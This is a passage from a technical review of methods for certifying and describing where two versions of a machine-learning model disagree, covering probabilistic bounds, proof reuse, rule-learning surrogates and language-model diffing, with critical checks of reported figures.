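P(Z exceeds its mean by at least t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

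A compressed network's output usually stays close to the original's, so the variance is small and Bernstein's inequality tends to give a better bound.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single input x, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and a tolerance of 0.5. The linear bounds are L = 0.09x − 0.45 and U = 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the tolerance, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Li and colleagues call this an 11.3% improvement, which is the relative reduction in the share of inputs left uncertified, while the certified share rises by 70%.

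Both figures are far below what the same linear bounds can prove. U never exceeds 0.43, so it always stays within the tolerance. L drops below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556, as it is for 22.2% of inputs, so at least 77.8% of inputs are within the tolerance. Bernstein's inequality allows the difference to be too low on as many as 74.3% of inputs and too high on another 2.1%, although the bound on U rules out any being too high. A low certified share may therefore result from the looseness of the inequality rather than from differences between the networks.

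With hundreds of inputs, the exact distribution of L and U is harder to calculate, although sampling can estimate it. A team could also sample inputs and run the two networks on them directly. If the networks agreed within the tolerance on all of about 30,000 random inputs, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they do so on at least 99.99% of inputs. SimCert's bound carries no such risk of sampling error because it is derived from the networks' weights.

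SimCert can also fix γ and find the certified radius, the farthest the chosen inputs can vary from an example while the guarantee still holds. Li and colleagues pruned an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. The worst-case column gives the radius within which NeuroDiff proves that every input stays within the tolerance. The next two columns require this of only 99.99% of inputs.

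| Share pruned | ε | Worst case | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Gain over worst case | Gain over Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 19.3% | 9.5% |

The gains in the table come from the unrounded radii. In their discussion, Li and colleagues report gains of 7.0% to 16.2% over Hoeffding's inequality and at least 15.7% over the worst case, but those ranges don't match their own radii. Radii in different rows aren't directly comparable because the tolerance grows with the amount of pruning.

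Giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of inputs therefore increased the radius by 9% to 20%. On a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Bernstein's inequality gave a radius of 0.032, which is 53% larger than the 0.021 that Hoeffding's inequality gave at the same γ.

These certificates bound the output difference, so they guarantee the same decision only where the reference network's margin is wide enough. The uniform distribution is also a poor model of real images, in which neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. As a result, 99.99% of the input volume could contain a much lower share of the inputs that users submit.

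### Reusing a proof after an update

Sometimes a team has already proved that the reference model has a required property, such as classifying an image correctly despite any small change to the pixels. The team can then check whether the new model has the same property instead of comparing the two models. Starting from scratch wastes the work that went into the first proof.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses part of that work. Its verifier looks for an input that violates the requirement by trying combinations of active and inactive neurons. When a combination is impossible, the verifier removes assumptions one at a time until it has a minimal unsat core, a set of assumptions that contradict one another but would stop doing so if any one were removed. In an example with three hidden neurons, assuming that the first is inactive produces a contradiction by itself, which rules out four of the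 eight combinations.

After the update, the verifier checks whether each core still leads to a contradiction in the new network. If so, it can skip every combination that contains that core; otherwise, it has to search those combinations again.

After quantization, every core remained valid in 17.4% of cases on the 45 aircraft networks, and at least 90% remained valid in all the others. Reusing the cores made verification 14.1 times as fast on average. Pruning invalidated more cores. After Li and Li removed 20% of the connections in eight small digit networks, at least 80% of the cores remained valid in 47.2% of cases, but fewer than 20% did in 16.7%. Reusing the cores made verification 9.2 times as fast on average, but much slower in three cases.

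These speedups are relative to a basic solver that Li and Li wrote, so they don't show how much a leading verifier would gain. The digit networks were also tiny, with at most 200 hidden neurons.

Proving that two networks meet the same requirement guarantees that they are equivalent only if the requirement determines the class. If both networks classify every image in a region as a four, they are decision equivalent there. But if the requirement is only that a collision-avoidance system never advise a sharp left turn in some situation, both networks could meet it while one advises a weak left turn and the other a weak right turn.

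A difference bound can also extend a proof about one network to an updated version of it. Suppose a team has proved that the reference network's score for "four" leads every other score by at least 0.3 throughout a region of inputs. If no score in the new network differs from the reference by more than 0.1 in that region, the lead can shrink by at most 0.2, so the new network also answers "four" everywhere in the region. The guaranteed lead is now only 0.1, so a second update of the same size would need a new proof.

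## Learning readable descriptions of where two models disagree

Exact comparison requires access to both models' internals and can take too long for large ones. A team that can only query the models, or can't wait for a proof, can instead learn an approximate description of the disagreement region from a sample. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Run both models on a sample of inputs.
2. Label each input "agree" or "differ".
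3. Train a small decision tree to predict these labels.
4. Turn each path that ends in "differ" into a rule.

For the two loan trees compared earlier, a good result would include the rule "income at least 50 and debt between 30 and 40". The method works for any two classifiers whose features a reader can understand.

### Measuring how good a description is

Accuracy is a misleading measure when disagreements are rare. If two models disagree on 2% of inputs, a tree that always predicts "agree" is 98% accurate but produces no rules describing where they disagree. There are also few disagreements to learn from, since a sample of 1,000 inputs would contain only about 20.

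Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, therefore use precision and recall. A set of rules flags an input if the input satisfies at least one rule. Then

precision = flagged inputs on which the models differ / all flagged inputs

recall = flagged inputs on which the models differ / all inputs on which the models differ.

These two numbers measure a description's fidelity, or how closely it matches the real disagreements. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. The number of rules matters too, because few people will read hundreds of them.

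In the pregnancy example, the rule "urine positive, scan negative" flags 7.7% of patients. The reference and retrained models disagree on 4.2% of patients, and the rule flags all of them, so its recall is 100% and its precision is about 54%. Adding "blood positive" to the rule raises the precision to 100%. Flagging every patient would also give 100% recall, but the precision would equal the disagreement rate, 4.2%. A rule is informative only if its precision is well above that rate.

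### Predicting disagreement directly

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) applies the basic recipe to binary classifiers with numeric features. Its method, DeltaXplainer, takes its sample from both models' training data. The main setting is the minimum share of the sample that each leaf must contain, and raising it gives fewer, broader rules.

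DeltaXplainer was tested on pairs of random forests. The first forest in each pair was trained on the first part of a stream of 10,000 cases, and the second was trained on that part plus the rest of the stream, which had been altered. In one test, the cases were artificial loan applications, and the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels were shifted. DeltaXplainer produced four rules describing where the two forests disagreed. One covers applicants with a salary above 170,825, an education level of at most 6.17 and an age above 109.62. The age is implausibly high because the ages had been shifted.

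The table gives average results for ELEC2, a dataset about electricity prices.

| Change to the later data | Smallest leaf allowed | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | one case | 39% | 39% | 62 |
| Random noise | 1% of the sample | 52% | 25% | 2 |
| Shuffled values | one case | 55% | 51% | 550 |
| Shuffled values | 1% of the sample | 57% | 51% | 30 |
| Constant shift | one case | 86% | 84% | 45 |
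| Constant shift | 1% of the sample | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

DeltaXplainer works best after a constant shift, which produces disagreements that lie close together. Shuffling scatters the disagreements, and 550 rules find only half of them. The reported accuracies imply that the two forests disagreed on about 45% of cases after shuffling, so flagging every case would have a precision of about 45%, only slightly below DeltaXplainer's 55%.

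In another test on artificial loan data, noise changed very few decisions. The unrestricted tree was 98% accurate, but its precision was 11% and its recall was 7%. A tree that always predicted "agree" would have been slightly more accurate. When Rida and colleagues required each leaf to contain at least 1% of the sample, DeltaXplainer found no rules.

### Imitating each model first

Another approach is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a more complex one, for each classifier and then compare the surrogates. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) uses lists of rules as surrogates. An optimization program chooses the rules that make the fewest errors within a limit on the total number of conditions. For example, the surrogate for a classifier of poisonous mushrooms had only one rule, "the odor is not almond, anise or none", which was right for 98.5% of the training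 data.

Two surrogates can have very different rules even if the models hardly differ, because correlated features can replace one another. Nair and colleagues therefore penalize the second surrogate for each of the first one's rules that it drops, a technique they call grounding. A program then pairs rules from the two lists to maximize the total similarity of the pairs. It can compare the rules' wording or the cases they cover. When it compares cases, the similarity of two rules is the number of cases that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers.

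The researchers tested the method by planting changes. They picked one rule, changed labels of training cases that only this rule covered, and retrained the model. Across seven datasets and three types of model, the comparison recovered almost all the planted changes when most of those cases had new labels and the grounding penalty was small. A large penalty preserved rules that the data no longer supported.

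Nair and colleagues also compared a random forest and a boosted ensemble that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The random forest was 80% accurate and the boosted ensemble 84%. The two models' rule lists had a similarity of only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four of the boosted ensemble's rules had no counterpart in the random forest's list.

However, the forest's surrogate matched the forest on only 81% of cases, and the boosted model's surrogate matched the boosted model on 94%. If two surrogates differ from their models on shares e₁ and e₂ of inputs, the disagreement rate between the surrogates can differ from the rate between the models by up to e₁ + e₂. Here that bound is 25 percentage points, so some differences between the rule lists may not exist between the models, and even two decision-equivalent models could have surrogates that disagree.

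### Joint surrogate trees

Haldar and colleagues make the surrogates easier to compare by growing them as one tree. At each node, the program chooses the question that best separates the classes for both models together. Let I₁ and I₂ be the impurity left by the best question for each model alone, and J the total impurity left by the best shared question. The general rule is to separate the two surrogates when

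I₁ + I₂ ≤ α × J.

With α = 1, the surrogates separate at the first question and form two unrelated trees. Lower values make them share more questions. The experiments used a simpler rule, which separates the surrogates only when one question can perfectly sort the classes for at least one of the models. After the trees separate, the program finds disagreements by comparing pairs of leaves, as in the exact test for two decision trees.

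In an example with breast cancer data, the surrogates for a logistic regression and a random forest diverge when one measurement is at least 116.05. In that region, the forest's surrogate always predicts 0, but the regression's surrogate predicts 1 if the same measurement is below 118.85 and another measurement is below 0.1. These limits define a rule for where the models differ.

On each of 13 datasets, Haldar and colleagues compared one pair of models with a large accuracy gap and one pair with a small gap. They limited each tree to six questions per path. The table shows some of the results, listing precision, recall and the number of rules in that order.

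| Dataset and accuracy gap | Disagreement rate | Separate surrogates | Joint tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), large | 20% | 96%, 88%, 70 | 96%, 88%, 18 |
| Adult (income), small | 8% | 45%, 29%, 155 | 46%, 16%, 17 |
| MAGIC, large | 25% | 75%, 58%, 363 | 75%, 52%, 25 |
| HELOC (credit), small | 17% | 30%, 19%, 234 | 25%, 6%, 15 |
| Waveform, small | 11% | 17%, 32%, 725 | 10%, 2%, 9 |

Across all comparisons, separate surrogates needed an average of 337 rules and joint trees needed 21. Precision was about the same, but the joint trees' recall was 23% lower in relative terms. Some descriptions were short but useless. On Waveform, for example, the joint tree's rules missed 98% of the disagreements and were no more precise than flagging inputs at random.

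The joint tree's F1 score was on average 90% higher than that of the basic recipe, a tree trained directly on "agree" and "differ", but most of that average comes from a few comparisons in which the direct tree found almost nothing. On HELOC, for instance, the joint tree scored 0.19 and the direct tree 0.03. The median gain was only about 7%, and the joint tree scored lower in 6 of the 18 comparisons listed. The overall difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The joint tree also needed more rules, 16 on average compared with 10.5.

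Its shared questions also show where in the models' decision process a disagreement arises, whereas a direct tree only marks the region where the models disagree.

Haldar and colleagues also trained a gradient-boosting model to predict disagreements directly. The model is too complex to read, but for the Adult pair with the small accuracy gap, it had an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the joint tree. The short rules from the shallow joint tree therefore missed many predictable disagreements for that pair.

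An optional refinement step adds another question to the leaves behind each rule if those leaves still contain mixed classes. One round raised precision by 11% on average and lowered recall by 15%, both in relative terms, and increased the number of rules from 21 to 29. Allowing seven questions everywhere produced 41 rules and lower precision than refinement did. Refinement therefore suits a team that wants few false alarms and can accept missing more disagreements.

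In a case study, engineers had altered an advertising model because it overestimated how many people who don't own their homes would respond. The joint tree showed that the change made this problem worse for some of these people outside the 25–34 age range, because the altered model predicted responses that the original had not.

### Searching for groups with high disagreement

A team may want to know where several models disagree most, without trying to describe every disagreement. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018), in *Controversy Rules*, score a group of cases by the average entropy of the classifiers' answers. For each case, the entropy is

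−Σ (over classes c) P(c) × log₂ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of classifiers that choose class c. With five classifiers and two classes, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for three to two. With only two classifiers, it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, so a group's score is simply its disagreement rate.

The program uses beam search. It scores all the one-condition descriptions, keeps the best 25, adds a condition to each, and repeats until the descriptions have three conditions. It ignores groups with fewer than 4% of the cases, so it can't report a smaller group even if the models disagree strongly there.

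The experiments used five types of classifier on eight datasets. On the *Titanic* data, the average score was 0.29. The highest-scoring group, at 0.84, was the 52 men in first or second class who boarded at Cherbourg. Naive Bayes predicted that most of them survived, often against the majority of the classifiers. On the mushroom data, the top three descriptions were worded differently but had the same score and covered the same number of cases (384), so a long list may contain few distinct findings.

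Some groups may rank highly by chance, so a team should measure their scores again on new cases.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A language model can also write the description. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) give a language model a sample of inputs with both classifiers' answers and ask it to describe how the classifiers differ. To test the description, they give it, new inputs and one classifier's answers to a second language model, which must predict the other classifier's answers.

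They report up to 80% overall accuracy for pairs of decision trees that disagree on 20% to 25% of inputs, but copying the known classifier's answers would be right 75% to 80% of the time. Looking separately at the cases where the classifiers differ is more informative. In one of the best results, on a blood donation dataset, the second model was right on 70% of those cases and on 83% of the cases where the classifiers agreed. The explanation therefore had a recall of 70% and a precision of only about 51% to 58% as a detector of disagreement.

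Giving the first language model the text of both decision trees helped considerably. On the same dataset, the best figures rose to 75% and 94%, or about 90% overall. Including the weights of logistic regressions or small neural networks made much less difference.

Language models are harder to compare than classifiers because they produce free text instead of a class. Model-diff, a method by Liu and colleagues, estimates how many plausible texts two models score differently. They checked it on 10^8 short number sequences, few enough to list in full, and the estimated proportions were close to the true ones. They then compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on texts of 100 tokens. Texts that the medium model scored as plausible and the small model scored as less plausible were about 30 times as common as the reverse. With 25 tokens, the two kinds were about equally common. Model-diff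 only counts the texts, so describing them requires reading examples. At 25 tokens, the small model gave better scores to some database text, and the medium model gave better scores to text about media decoders.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading and tests each description. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes a difference. Another scores how well new responses fit that description, without being told which of the two models being compared wrote them. A description passes if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

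The method recovered all 36 personalities that Pope and colleagues planted with hidden instructions. It also found side effects of editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, while a standard yes/no personality test showed almost no change. A description can pass the method's test even if parts of it are false or the difference is small. After another model had "unlearned" *Harry Potter*, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed on one set of prompts, but the scores would correctly order a pair of responses, one from each model, only about 59% of the time.

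In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions written by language models with descriptions based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They measured how often each description applied to new pairs of responses and, when it did, how often it correctly identified the model. The two methods scored about equally well, but the language models' descriptions were less tied to particular symbols. Descriptions from both methods showed that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the model it was compared with, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

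Frequency and accuracy don't measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the differences between two language models. In one test, Kempf and colleagues used a model trained to assume its user was female. Neither method found the assumption, because it rarely affected answers to the 1,000 sampled prompts.

For text classifiers, testers can choose the possible descriptions in advance. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) alters labeled texts in ten ways, each with a known effect on the correct answer, then compares successive versions of a classifier on the altered texts. Over three updates, it found 16 cases in which behavior got worse, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A failure is easy to describe because the tester knows which alteration caused it, but the method misses changes in behavior that the ten alterations don't reveal.

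### Checking a learned rule

A learned rule is a hypothesis about where the two models disagree, and a team can test it on inputs that weren't used to find it. If a rule flags 2% of inputs, about 100 of 5,000 new inputs from the team's logs will satisfy it. If the models differ on 90 of these 100, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the rule's precision is 82% to 95%. This test runs the original models, so its result doesn't depend on how accurately any surrogate used to learn the rule imitates them.

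The team also needs to sample inputs that no rule flags, to find disagreements the description misses. If the models agree on all of 3,000 such inputs, the disagreement rate among unflagged inputs is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the description is a single rule that flags 2% of inputs with 90% precision, its recall would then be at least about 95%.

For small models, exact methods can replace both tests. A solver can look for an input that satisfies the rule but gets the same class from both models. If no such input exists, the models disagree on every input that satisfies the rule. For "urine positive, scan negative", the solver would find the patient with a negative blood test, whom both models classify as "no". A second search can look for an input on which the models disagree but that satisfies none of the rules. If that search also finds nothing, the rules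 describe the disagreement region exactly.

### Do these descriptions help people?

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users familiar with a model may adjust to an update more slowly, and make avoidable errors in the meantime, if they don't understand what changed. Readable descriptions of the disagreements should help, but there appears to be no published user study of whether they improve people's decisions. Rida and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, and Haldar and colleagues use the number of rules and conditions as a stand-in for readability.

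The closest evidence comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025). Participants corrected a software agent that collected colored balls on a grid, then judged whether an updated agent was better. Some saw the old and new agents side by side on the board where their scores differed most. Others saw them on the same board as before or on a random one, and a control group saw no comparison. Seeing the board with the largest difference made participants significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. It also made them less likely to assume that their corrections had improved the agent. The study supports showing people well-chosen disagreements, but it tested demonstrations of game-playing agents, not written rules about classifiers.
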